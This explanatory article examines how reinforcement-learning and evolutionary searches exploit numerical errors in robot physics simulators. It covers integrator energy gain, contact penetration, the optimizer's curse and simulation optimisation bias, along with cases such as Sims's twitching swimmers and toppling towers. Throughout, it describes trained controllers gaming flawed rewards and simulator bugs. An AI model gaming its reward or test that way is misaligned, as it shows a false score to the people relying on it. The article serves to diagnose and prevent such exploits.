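# How reinforcement learning exploits numerical errors in simulated environments

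## What does a physics simulator compute, and where do its errors come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to score higher. In robotics, most of this training happens in a physics simulator, a program that approximates how bodies move and collide, and engineers then transfer the trained controller to a real machine. A *numerical artifact* is simulator behaviour that comes from how the program computes its equations, not from the equations themselves. Sometimes training produces a controller that scores well because of an artifact. The controller's behaviour is an *exploit* if removing the artifact also removes the extra score.

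The controller, called a *policy*, is usually a neural network. It maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Training consists of *episodes*, which are attempts of limited length. After each decision the environment outputs a number called the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. Most algorithms weight each successive reward slightly less, by a factor γ just below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and they search for the policy with the highest expected return.

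*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains legged robots to cross rough ground without seeing it, using a reward that sums nineteen weighted terms. Two terms reward matching a commanded velocity. Others penalize motor torque, feet that slide and feet that press too hard, and ending an episode early brings a large penalty. Nearly all of these terms depend on values the simulator calculates, so an error in a foot's speed or in a contact force directly changes the reward.

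### One control step

*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. One of its robots is the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized machine with twelve leg motors, trained in Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework built on Nvidia's PhysX engine. Each physics update advances simulated time by one *timestep*, written h, which is 0.005 seconds here. The policy makes a decision every four timesteps, or 50 times a second, so the *control step* (the time between decisions) is 0.02 seconds. A default 10-second episode therefore contains 500 decisions and 2,000 physics updates. Pan and colleagues use the same timing with 20-second episodes, and so does *LocoWM* (2026), which trains a wheeled version of the Go2.

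At the start of each control step, the policy takes 42 numbers as input (the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and its own previous action) and outputs twelve target angles, one for each joint. The targets stay fixed for four timesteps. A spring-like rule turns them into torques that increase with each joint's distance from its target, minus a damping term that resists fast motion. With the gains in *LocoWM*, a leg motor at rest reaches its limit of 23.5 newton-metres when the joint is about half a radian from its target.

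The simulator computes the robot's accelerations a from its motor torques τ, current pose q and velocity v by solving M(q)a + b(q, v) = τ, where M describes how the robot's mass is distributed and b collects gravity and the effects of rotation. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes a few microseconds, even for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom. This step introduces little error while the robot touches nothing.

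Collision detection finds which bodies touch. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a coarse pass discards pairs of bodies that are far apart, and a fine pass computes contact points, surface directions and the gap or overlap for the remaining pairs. The simulator runs these tests only at single instants, one timestep apart. A foot coming down at 2 metres per second moves a centimetre in a 5-millisecond timestep, so it can be almost a centimetre inside the floor before the simulator registers contact. This overlap between bodies that should be solid is called *penetration*. A fast object may even pass right through a thin wall between two tests.

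Collision detection can also report contacts that do not exist. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark episodes in which a robot arm put a can into a basket and the can then shot out. They traced the fault to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1, which made the engine's distance routine treat triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area. The routine then reported overlaps of around 2 centimetres between objects that were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. In one episode the can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single timestep. This is an artifact but not an exploit, because the policy had placed the can correctly and failed the episode due to the error.

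Once the simulator has a list of contacts, the *contact solver* searches for contact and friction forces that stop the bodies from sinking further into each other. Contacts can push but not pull, and friction cannot exceed a set fraction of the pressing force. Because the robot's trunk links its feet, a force under one foot changes the motion of the others, so the solver has to find all the forces together. It normally starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly until the remaining error falls below a preset *solver tolerance* or, very often, until it reaches a fixed number of iterations. Any remaining error carries over into the simulated motion.

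Many engines simplify the contact problem before solving it. Some replace the friction law with one that is easier to solve, and some let contacts compress slightly, like stiff springs. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators they train in, points out that in a spring-like model, how far a loaded body sinks depends on the chosen stiffness. Penetration can thus occur because bodies move between two collision tests, because contacts are soft, or because the solver stops before it finishes, and a different setting affects each cause. Abuelsamen found no study that measured which cause contributes most when a hand grips an object.

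After an engine lets bodies overlap, it must separate them again, which is called *penetration resolution*. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that engines don't prevent the overlap because correcting positions exactly requires further rounds of collision detection, which take a lot of computation. Engines commonly add a small separating velocity instead. If this gives a body more energy than it lost as it entered the overlap, the simulation gains *spurious energy*, which is mechanical energy that no motor or outside force supplied.

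The *integrator* finishes the timestep by turning accelerations into new velocities and positions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, sets out two simple rules:

- Explicit Euler uses the old state for both updates: x_new = x + hv and v_new = v + ha.
- Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and moves the body with the result: v_new = v + ha, then x_new = x + hv_new.

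Either way, the simulator holds the acceleration a constant for the whole timestep, even though a landing foot or a stiff spring changes it in much less time. The size of the resulting error depends on both the rule and h.

Rounding affects every stage of the simulation. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format on graphics processors, holds about seven significant decimal digits. Rounding errors are usually much smaller than the other errors, but precautions against them can cause problems too. The faulty threshold in PhysX was 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number, so it was probably first added to guard against rounding errors.

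After the fourth timestep the environment calculates the reward from the new state, the policy receives its next observation, and the loop starts again.

### Why designers accept the errors

Policies need a lot of practice. Pan and colleagues simulate 4,096 robots at once on one graphics processor and collect about 590 million decisions in a training run. At 0.02 seconds per decision, that is roughly 137 days of robot time, computed in about 2.4 billion physics updates. Doing this on hardware would mean months of falls, repairs and supervision, so researchers train in simulation first, a practice that *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes as nearly universal in locomotion research.

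With numbers like these, any gain in accuracy that slows the simulator adds noticeable computing time. Halving the timestep doubles the number of physics updates needed for the same amount of experience. Contact solving is a bigger problem because its computing time often grows faster than the number of contacts, as Borse and colleagues note. Designers can recover speed with larger timesteps or fewer solver iterations, but *PaletteSim* (2026), which presents a learned simulator as an alternative, repeats the usual warning that both can compromise accuracy or stability.

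There is some history in this as well. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, trace the fixed-timestep methods of most robotics simulators to computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries took another route. Their tools estimate the error of each step and shorten the step until the estimate falls below a limit that the user has set. Robots are awkward for such tools because hard contacts change forces so abruptly that the steps become minute. Kurtz and Castro's own integrator eases the problem, and it runs a cluttered two-armed scene at more than three times real time. A single copy at that speed would still need over six weeks to gather 137 days of experience. (A walking robot is a simpler scene, so the comparison is rough.)

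Some designers may not have to accept this trade-off. Abuelsamen cites a timing breakdown from MuJoCo Playground, another training framework, in which updating the policy took most of the time and physics only a few percent. When physics takes so small a share, a finer timestep would slow training only slightly, and a coarse one may just be a setting that nobody has revisited.

### Artifacts, modelling errors and badly specified rewards

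A simulated robot's odd behaviour can come from wrong equations as well as from numerical artifacts. A *modelling error* is a difference from reality that would remain if the program solved its equations exactly. Bao and colleagues give the example of motors, which simulators often treat as perfect sources of torque, whereas real motors respond late and are limited by voltage and heat. A policy that relies on instant torque will do better in simulation than on the robot, and solving the equations more accurately will not reveal the problem.

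*Ostrich* (2026) measures a modelling error in three simulators used to reproduce the recorded path of a wheeled robot driving over a pallet. Their timesteps ranged from 0.25 to 50 milliseconds, yet their errors on new runs were fairly close, at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.32 metres. In all three, the error was concentrated in runs with a lot of turning. Each simulator assumed a constant friction coefficient, but the real robot's response to steering varied from run to run, so the error probably comes from the friction model they shared rather than from any one contact solver.

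Artifacts and modelling errors both contribute to the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system, but the standard remedies address them differently. In *domain randomisation*, designers train a policy across many simulations, drawing physical parameters such as mass and friction at random for each. Bao and colleagues also list motor strength, delays and sensor noise, but not the timestep or the solver. *Sim-to-sim transfer*, running a policy trained in one simulator in another, does change the computation, but it can miss an error that both simulators share, such as the constant friction in *Ostrich*.

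A badly specified reward is a separate problem, because it can be exploited even when the simulator works correctly. In a classic example from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies and varies the best-scoring designs in each generation; the score, or fitness, plays the part of the return. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that Sims scored creatures on land by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep going.

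A tall body standing upright stores potential energy, which turns into speed when it falls, as it would for a real tower. The creatures were exploiting the score, which counted a fall as travel, so Sims left the physics alone and changed the procedure. Each creature was first simulated without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and then the measurement began.

Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator and had similar trouble twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became towers that did not move. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which earned scores almost ten times as high. Lehman and colleagues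 attribute both Sims's and Krcah's towers to misspecified fitness functions, and classify them separately from other creatures of Sims's that gained speed from integration errors.

A *refinement test* can separate these cases in practice. A researcher reruns the trained policy, without retraining it, using a smaller timestep, a tighter solver tolerance or higher numerical precision, and checks whether the return holds up. An exploit is numerical if its gain shrinks when the computation becomes more accurate. Sims's towers should keep their speed under this test, since a tower falls about as fast when the timestep is smaller. A policy that depends on idealised motors should also keep its return. For the Go2, a suitable rerun would use a timestep of 0.002 seconds and ten timesteps per action, the settings Li and colleagues use for another of their robots. The policy would still choose an action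 50 times a second, and only the physics would be computed more finely.

The refinement has to address the right error, though. Zhou and colleagues placed their can in its basket in 300 different poses, with no robot present, and PhysX ejected it in 91% of them at a median speed of 8.8 metres per second. When they raised the number of solver iterations, the percentage barely changed and the median speed rose to 16.8 metres per second, presumably because the solver was correcting more fully for an overlap that had never existed. Using a much smaller threshold in collision detection did work, and none of the 20 false contacts they had traced came back.

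Some artifacts also survive a smaller timestep. In several widely used engines, including MuJoCo, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface, at a height proportional to its sliding speed. Kurtz and Castro report that in MuJoCo this "gliding" does not vanish as the timestep shrinks, because it comes from a simplification that makes the contact problem easier to solve. It seems more sensible to call gliding an artifact than a modelling error, even though the simplified law is the simulator's equation, because the law is there to help the solver and nobody proposes it as a description of friction. A policy that exploits gliding would need to be rerun with a different contact formulation, since a smaller timestep alone could miss the problem.

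## Why does optimisation seek out a simulator's errors?

Training ranks policies by their simulated returns. A policy can rank highly because it does the task well or because the simulator's errors inflate its return, and the return alone does not distinguish these cases. A search that keeps the highest-scoring policy out of many therefore tends to keep one whose return is inflated by errors.

Suppose many policies all have a true return of 100, and the simulator adds an independent error to each one, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5. A policy picked at random scores 100 on average. The best of 100 policies scores about 112.5, and the best of 1,000 about 116. No policy is better than any other, so the whole surplus is error. Searching more policies always increases this surplus on average, but slowly. The best of a million would score about 124.

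If the policies do differ in quality, selection still helps, but less than it seems to. For example, if the true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 1,000 appears to score about 123, but its true return averages about 111.5, so half of the apparent improvement is error. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, traces the usual name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler (2006).

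In an experiment, the obvious remedy is to test the winner again. Retesting also works in a simulator when errors come from random starting positions or simulated sensor noise, because the second test draws new random values. It does not work for most numerical artifacts, because the same policy in the same simulator will produce the same artifact and score 112.5 again.

Errors are also unlikely to be equally large everywhere. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 policies move gently and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 100 rely on violent contacts and have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best gentle policy scores about 103 and the best violent one about 125, so the winner almost always comes from the tenth of policies that the program simulates worst. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), Koos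 and colleagues similarly hypothesised in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena.

Real training changes a policy a little at a time, rather than drawing independent candidates as in this example. Similar policies usually have similar errors, which gives training fewer separate chances to get a lucky error but also lets it gradually improve a weak exploit once it finds one.

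### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the selection effect a precise form for robot training. They consider domain randomisation, with the physical parameters ξ of each simulated world drawn from a fixed distribution. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in world ξ, and let J(θ) be its average over all possible worlds. Training can only use a sample of n worlds, so it maximises an estimate:

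Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + J(θ, ξ₂) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the amount by which the best score in the sample exceeds, on average, the best score that any policy could achieve over all worlds:

SOB = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

Here E is the average over all the samples of n worlds that the designer might have drawn. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which for a maximum means that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Let θ* be the truly best policy. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*. Averaged over all samples, the score of θ* is J(θ*), the true optimum, so the average highest score cannot be below it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same step to show that decisions fitted to data generally look better than they are.

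In a small example, there are two equally likely worlds. Policy A earns 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and policy B does the reverse, so each has a true average of 5. A designer who trains in one randomly drawn world always finds a policy that scores 10 there, which is 5 above its true average, so the bias is 5. If the designer draws two worlds, half the time they are the same world and the best score is 10, and otherwise the best score is 5. The best score then averages 7.5, and the bias drops to 2.5. With 100 draws, the bias is about 0.4.

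Muratore and colleagues wanted to know when a designer can stop training, which depends on a related quantity. The *optimality gap* of a candidate policy θᶜ is the return it gives up compared with the best possible policy:

G(θᶜ) = max over θ of J(θ) − J(θᶜ)

Nobody can average over infinitely many worlds, so they replace both terms with sample averages:

Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

The estimated gap is the best score any policy reaches in the sample minus the candidate's score in the same sample. On average, it overstates the true gap by exactly the simulation optimisation bias.

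The estimated gap falls, on average, as n grows. An average over n + 1 worlds equals the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave one world out. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller average gives a result at least as high as using one policy for all of them. The expected best score with n + 1 worlds is therefore no higher than with n, while the expected score of a fixed candidate stays the same.

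Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a passenger in a catapult, who is on either Mars or Venus and must set the spring for the lowest possible flight without knowing which. They add some random error to the best setting for 30 sampled worlds, to imitate an imperfect optimiser. The resulting shot is about 4.2 metres higher than the true optimum, the estimated gap is about 5.0 metres, and the bias is about 0.9 metres. (The difference between the two gaps should equal the bias, and the mismatch is probably sampling noise.)

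Nobody can compute the maximum in the estimator for a neural network, so the method trains several reference policies on fresh samples of worlds and compares the candidate with each reference in that reference's own worlds. Training stops once an upper confidence bound on the gap falls below a chosen threshold. The quality of the references depends on the learning algorithm, and some do worse than the candidate. This gives a negative gap, which the definition rules out, so the method substitutes a better reference or counts the gap as zero.

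### Errors that every world shares

The proof assumes that the sampled worlds are an unbiased sample of the worlds that matter. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the training distribution covers the target, which nobody can guarantee when the target is a real machine. Numerical artifacts break this assumption because all the sampled worlds usually run on the same solver with the same timestep.

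Write b(θ) for the return that policy θ gains or loses through numerical error. Each simulated world then reports J(θ, ξ) + b(θ), and the average over n worlds is

(1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] + b(θ)

As n grows, the first part approaches the true average J(θ). The second part, b(θ), does not change, so even with unlimited worlds the search maximises J(θ) + b(θ).

Training in more worlds can even lead to a worse choice of policy. Suppose the earlier example also has a policy C, with a true return of 3 in both worlds and a further 4 from a solver error, so that it scores 7 everywhere. A designer who trains in one world picks A or B, which score 10 by luck and have a true return of 5. With 100 worlds, that luck averages out and A and B score close to 5, but the solver error is the same in every world, so the designer almost always picks C. The estimated optimality gap of C is then almost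 always zero, although its true gap is 2.

Numerical error also depends somewhat on the physical parameters. For example, a light robot may gain energy from a contact where a heavy one would not. Randomising these parameters then weakens the exploit, but the score still includes the error averaged over all worlds.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolySim* that, for humanoid robots too, even wide randomisation of a simulator's parameters leaves its contact solver and integrator unchanged. They trained policies in three simulators at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis) and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo, where the success rate was 52.8% higher than for a policy trained in IsaacSim alone. In the notation above, an exploit that works in only one of three equally weighted engines keeps a third of its gain.

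This result supports the argument but doesn't isolate numerical error, because the engines also differ in their physical assumptions. The mixture is also less varied than it looks, since IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX. The training system aligns the integration step across engines where it can, so errors that come mainly from a coarse timestep may appear in all three. Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture can have a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. However, they assume that reality is closer to some mixture than to any one engine, and they use the best mixing weights, which a designer would not know.

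### Does an imperfect simulator always contain an exploit?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models (rules that give the probabilities of the next state) as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The first model gives policy π a higher return than π′, and the second gives π′ a higher return than π. The main theorem is that, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, every pair of models is exploitable except trivial ones, where all policies score the same, and equivalent ones, which rank all policies identically.

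The proof compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the gradients agree everywhere, the models must rank all policies the same way. The result also holds when only good policies are considered, meaning those with returns within any fixed distance of the best.

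Much of the paper concerns world models, which are simulators that a neural network learns from data, but the result does not require the simulator to be learned. The paper defines a model as any transition model or approximation to one, names sim-to-real robotics as a related case, and says the definition applies in principle wherever a proxy model guides optimisation. A hand-written physics engine fits that description. One can isolate numerical artifacts by taking the engine as the first model and the exact solution of its equations as the second.

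The theorem's assumptions fit robot training less well. It requires finitely many states and actions, which is perhaps the smaller problem, since a computer stores only finitely many numbers. It also requires a set of policies that allows every small change to the action probabilities, separately in each state. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are states, so it cannot make all of these changes, and the theorem does not strictly cover it. The local half of the argument still applies, because wherever the gradients of the two returns with respect to the network's weights point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other.

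A more practical limitation is that the models may rank two policies in opposite orders by only a tiny margin. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also gives a condition that rules out disagreements in which both margins exceed ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, these are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(ε/δ), where γ is the discount factor and δ measures the largest difference between the models' next-state probabilities. Small errors thus matter more when the policy is trained to look further ahead.

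This guarantee rules out almost nothing for physics engines. Most are close to deterministic, and if two deterministic simulators produce next states that differ even in the last digit, δ takes its maximum value of 1. The paper's exact bound then excludes only differences in return larger than 1/(1 − γ) − 1. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 99, and the highest possible return is 100. Lei and colleagues use a different measure, which counts nearby states as nearly the same, but their bound requires the return to change smoothly with the state. Contact often violates this requirement, since a millimetre can determine whether a foot clears a step.

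### What makes an error exploitable

The theorem shows that opposite rankings exist, but not that training will find one that matters. That happens only if the policy can reach the error, the error raises the reward and repeats reliably, and the search finds a path to it.

Whether optimisation can reach an error depends on the robot as much as on the simulator. A 32-bit number overflows above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but no joint with a realistic speed limit will get near that value. A foot, however, can overlap the floor at every step.

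Whether an error raises the reward depends on the task. The PhysX fault that shot cans out of a basket was easy to trigger, but it lowered the policy's reward, so training would have pushed a policy away from it. If the reward had been for throwing the can as far as possible, the same fault would have been a very effective way to increase it. An artifact that adds speed must also raise the reward by more than the penalties for any extra torque or hard footfalls it requires.

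Training maximises the average return, so it matters how reliably an artifact works. Suppose an artifact adds 50 to the return when it works and the attempt subtracts 20 when it fails. Attempting it raises the average only if it works more than about 29% of the time. In a deterministic simulator with a single starting position, even an artifact that needs very precise conditions works every time. Random starting positions and noisy sensors make it harder to repeat. Jakobi relied on this in 1997 when he proposed that controllers that are reliably fit in a noisy simulation will transfer to reality however inaccurate the simulation is, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues recount. By the shared-bias argument, that hypothesis may have a limit, because noise removes exploits that need precise conditions but not a solver error that occurs across a broad range of motions.

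### How different searches find a path

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate. One mutation can turn a design that does not use an artifact into one that does, even if every design in between would score worse, and copying then preserves the change. Lehman and colleagues devote one category of their anecdotes, "unintended debugging", to evolution exploiting unknown bugs in software or hardware. They selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, so the collection is good evidence that evolution can find such bugs, but not of how often it does.

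Policy gradient methods, which train most of today's simulated robots, also treat the simulator as a black box. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, and the algorithm makes actions more likely when they led to better returns than expected. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) notes that this copes well with the abrupt changes of contact, but that the estimates become noisier with longer episodes and more action dimensions. The algorithm can exploit an artifact without any model of how it works, but only after the policy has triggered it by chance.

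Longer training makes exploration more likely to find a simulator's errors. The training run that Pan and colleagues describe had about 590 million decisions, or some 590,000 full episodes. An artifact that random exploration triggers in one episode in a thousand would occur hundreds of times. One that occurs in one episode in a million would probably not appear, and a single occurrence would have little effect among thousands of ordinary episodes. An artifact is easier to find when reward rises gradually on the way to it, because each small gain makes the next one more likely.

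Random actions also blur the reward. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) show in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that averaging over noise smooths out small features of the objective. Suppose an exploit adds 50 to the reward, but only when a joint angle falls within a window 0.01 radians wide. If the noise in the angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, a policy aimed at the centre of the window hits it about 4% of the time and gains about 2 on average. If the standard deviation falls to 0.01 radians, the average gain rises to about 19. Exploration noise often shrinks during training, so a narrow exploit can become attractive late in a run.

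A differentiable simulator allows a third kind of search, which takes derivatives through every physics update to compute how the return changes with each of the policy's parameters. It can therefore find a direction of improvement from far fewer samples. Contact causes problems for this method. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a return that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so every sample gives a gradient of zero, even though averaging the return over noise produces an objective with a clear slope. A policy gradient estimate still detects that slope because it compares returns on the two sides.

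Replacing the jump with a steep ramp helps less than one might expect. In another of their examples, a gradient estimate equals 0 with probability 1 − β and 1/β with probability β, so its true average is 1. If β is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time, and the search appears to have reached a flat region. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes a related problem. Contact gradients are zero when objects do not touch, so a robot cannot learn from them that touching an object would increase its reward.

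This suggests that derivatives will often miss artifacts behind a sudden contact, but may be especially good at finding smooth ones. The derivatives describe the equations as the program computes them, including any errors, so if a joint gains a little more spurious energy the faster it swings, the gradient points towards faster swinging from the start. This is an inference, because Suh and colleagues compared how well the methods optimise and did not count exploits.

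The difference between the methods may also be shrinking. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) reviews several techniques that smooth stiff contacts or reduce the weight of unreliable derivatives. Techniques that help a search find useful contacts should also help it find faulty ones. A derivative-based search that finds no exploit is weak evidence that the simulator has none, since an evolutionary search of the same simulator could still jump to one.

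## How do the timestep and the integrator give an agent free energy?

Holding acceleration constant for a whole timestep causes errors, which always add energy under some integrators. The energy gain rises smoothly as a body moves back and forth faster, so a search can find the exploit through small changes.

### Explicit Euler on a spring

A mass on a frictionless spring has acceleration −ω²x, where x is its displacement from its rest position and ω is its natural frequency. At ω = 10 radians per second, it completes about 1.6 swings a second. Its energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), where v is its velocity, and this should never change.

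Explicit Euler computes x_new = x + hv and v_new = v − hω²x. Putting these into the energy formula gives two terms in xv that cancel, and what remains is

E_new = (1 + h²ω²) · E

Explicit Euler adds energy to an undamped harmonic oscillator at every step, whatever the position or speed. On a graph with axes ωx and v, the true motion follows a circle. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent to that circle, so it always lands outside it, where the energy is higher.

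With ω = 10 and h = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, which compounds to 2.70 over one second. With h = 0.001, it grows by a factor of 1.11 over the same second. With ω = 50 and h = 0.01, it grows by a quarter at each step. Over one second, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hω²), so halving the timestep halves the exponent and doubling the frequency quadruples it.

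Unlimited energy growth would normally crash the simulation and earn the policy nothing, so the error is more useful when something else removes energy. If drag slows the mass at a rate d, so that its acceleration is −ω²x − dv, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − hd + h²ω² on average. With h = 0.01 and d = 5 per second, a slow oscillation at ω = 10 decays as it should (a factor of 0.96), but a fast one at ω = 50 grows (a factor of 1.20).

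Motors produce a similar surplus without any spring. When a constant force F acts on a mass m for one timestep h, explicit Euler adds h²F²/2m more kinetic energy than the work done by the force, or hF²/2m per second. At h = 0.01 seconds, a force of 10 newtons adds 5 joules of spurious energy per second to a 0.1-kilogram part and half a joule per second to a 1-kilogram part.

### Sims's swimmers

Karl Sims ran into this problem when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the free energy this produced pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

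The formulas above may explain why the parts were small as well as quick, since a given force produces a larger energy surplus in a lighter part. Sims's design may also have helped. In the version he published, a joint's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two parts it connected, so a tiny paddle on a big body could have a very strong muscle. The extra energy alone could not move the creature forward, because internal forces cannot move a body's centre of mass. Presumably the paddle moved faster than its muscle could really have driven it, and so pushed harder against the water.

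This is good evidence that the exploit occurred, since Sims is one of the paper's co-authors. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also offers a video with outtakes of unexpected cheating. However, the anecdote gives no timestep, speed or count of cheating creatures, so nobody can check how much of their speed came from the integrator. Sims's published simulator used a Runge-Kutta method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when necessary. (Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that evolved to enlarge their own timestep, but those gained their energy from overlap with the ground.)

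### Other integrators

Semi-implicit Euler updates the body's position using the new velocity. On the same spring, it keeps v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant, so the energy fluctuates only within fixed limits when hω is below 2. Above 2, the motion grows without bound.

Implicit Euler evaluates the force at the end of the step, which requires solving an equation. It divides the energy by 1 + h²ω² at each step, so it damps motion that should continue. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) evaluates the forces four times per step and combines the results. For a mass released from rest, the table gives the energy after one simulated second at h = 0.01, as a multiple of the starting energy.

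| Integrator | ω = 10 rad/s | ω = 50 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 2.70 | about 4.9 billion |
| Semi-implicit Euler | between 0.95 and 1.05 | between 0.80 and 1.33 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.37 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| RK4 | 0.999999 | 0.98 |

RK4 takes about four times as much computation per step as Euler, so a fair comparison gives Euler four steps for each RK4 step. Boedecker and Diehl, in *Systems and Simulation*, a university lecture, test the two methods on the equation ds/dt = s. Starting from s = 1, the exact answer after one unit of time is 2.718. Four Euler steps give 2.441, and one RK4 step gives 2.708.

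A policy may benefit from artificial damping even though damping doesn't create energy. If the reward penalises shaking, an integrator that removes fast vibration makes a jerky controller look smooth. A policy can also exploit a bounded energy error by timing its actions. With semi-implicit Euler at ω = 50 and h = 0.01, a mass that leaves its spring at the best instant has up to 6.7% more kinetic energy than the spring held. A machine that could repeatedly reload and release the spring might gain this surplus each time. Both possibilities are inferences from the formulas, not reported exploits.

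The energy bound also depends on the spring being so simple. In a chain of rotating links, the forces depend on velocity as well as position, and semi-implicit Euler can then gain energy without limit. The *Computation* chapter of the MuJoCo simulator's manual describes a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges under MuJoCo's version of semi-implicit Euler, loses energy under an implicit method and conserves energy well under RK4. According to the chapter, a fast-spinning free body with uneven mass can also gain energy if the integrator treats its gyroscopic forces explicitly.

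### What simulators use now

MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler, because its developers consider semi-implicit Euler strictly better. Semi-implicit Euler is also DART's default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*, and Le Lidec and colleagues use it in their comparison of contact solvers.

MuJoCo's default integrator is semi-implicit Euler with joint damping treated implicitly. Its developers now recommend implicitfast for most models. This method also treats most other velocity-dependent forces implicitly, but it leaves out those that arise between rotating links because they take a lot of computation, which is why the pendulum still diverges. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton, a simulator that can run MuJoCo's physics on graphics processors, uses implicitfast by default for better stability on stiff systems. In September 2026 MuJoCo added another integrator, discrete,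 which also treats springs implicitly and solves contacts in the same calculation, but adds some damping.

Less is public about PhysX. According to a reply in *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, PhysX calculates a joint motor's torque from the position and velocity at the end of the step. That is an implicit rule, so a stiff motor should lose energy instead of gaining it. Another post in the thread cites the PhysX 4.1 manual, which warns that jointed bodies may need speed limits or extra damping to stay stable at high rotation speeds.

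Some games still use explicit Euler. CryEngine's *In Depth Simulation Description* calls the engine's method forward Euler, another name for explicit Euler, and explains that the engine splits a step into substeps when the step exceeds an object's limit.

### Why contact makes every integrator less accurate

An integrator's error over a fixed simulated time is proportional to the timestep raised to a power called the integrator's order. Halving the timestep therefore halves the error of Euler methods, which have order 1, and divides the error of RK4, which has order 4, by 16. These figures assume that forces change smoothly during the step.

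Contact breaks this assumption. If a foot lands partway through a step, the integrator can misplace the moment of landing by up to a whole timestep, which puts the foot's position off by a matching amount. That error shrinks only in proportion to h, even with RK4. Le Lidec and colleagues say they use a simple integrator because simulators that advance in fixed steps lose this order of accuracy. They add that more advanced implicit methods stay stable under stiff forces, but stability doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

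Contact can also make a harmless error accumulate. Suppose a ball always rebounds at exactly the speed at which it lands. Under semi-implicit Euler, it lands slower than it took off by gh, where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the timestep. Under explicit Euler, it lands faster by the same amount. At h = 0.005 seconds, the difference is about 5 centimetres per second. This difference doesn't depend on the length of the flight, so under explicit Euler the ball gains more speed from many tiny hops than from a few large ones. Without the bounce, the semi-implicit error would stay small, but each rebound reverses the velocity and the ball loses energy again on the next flight.

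### The control step and damping

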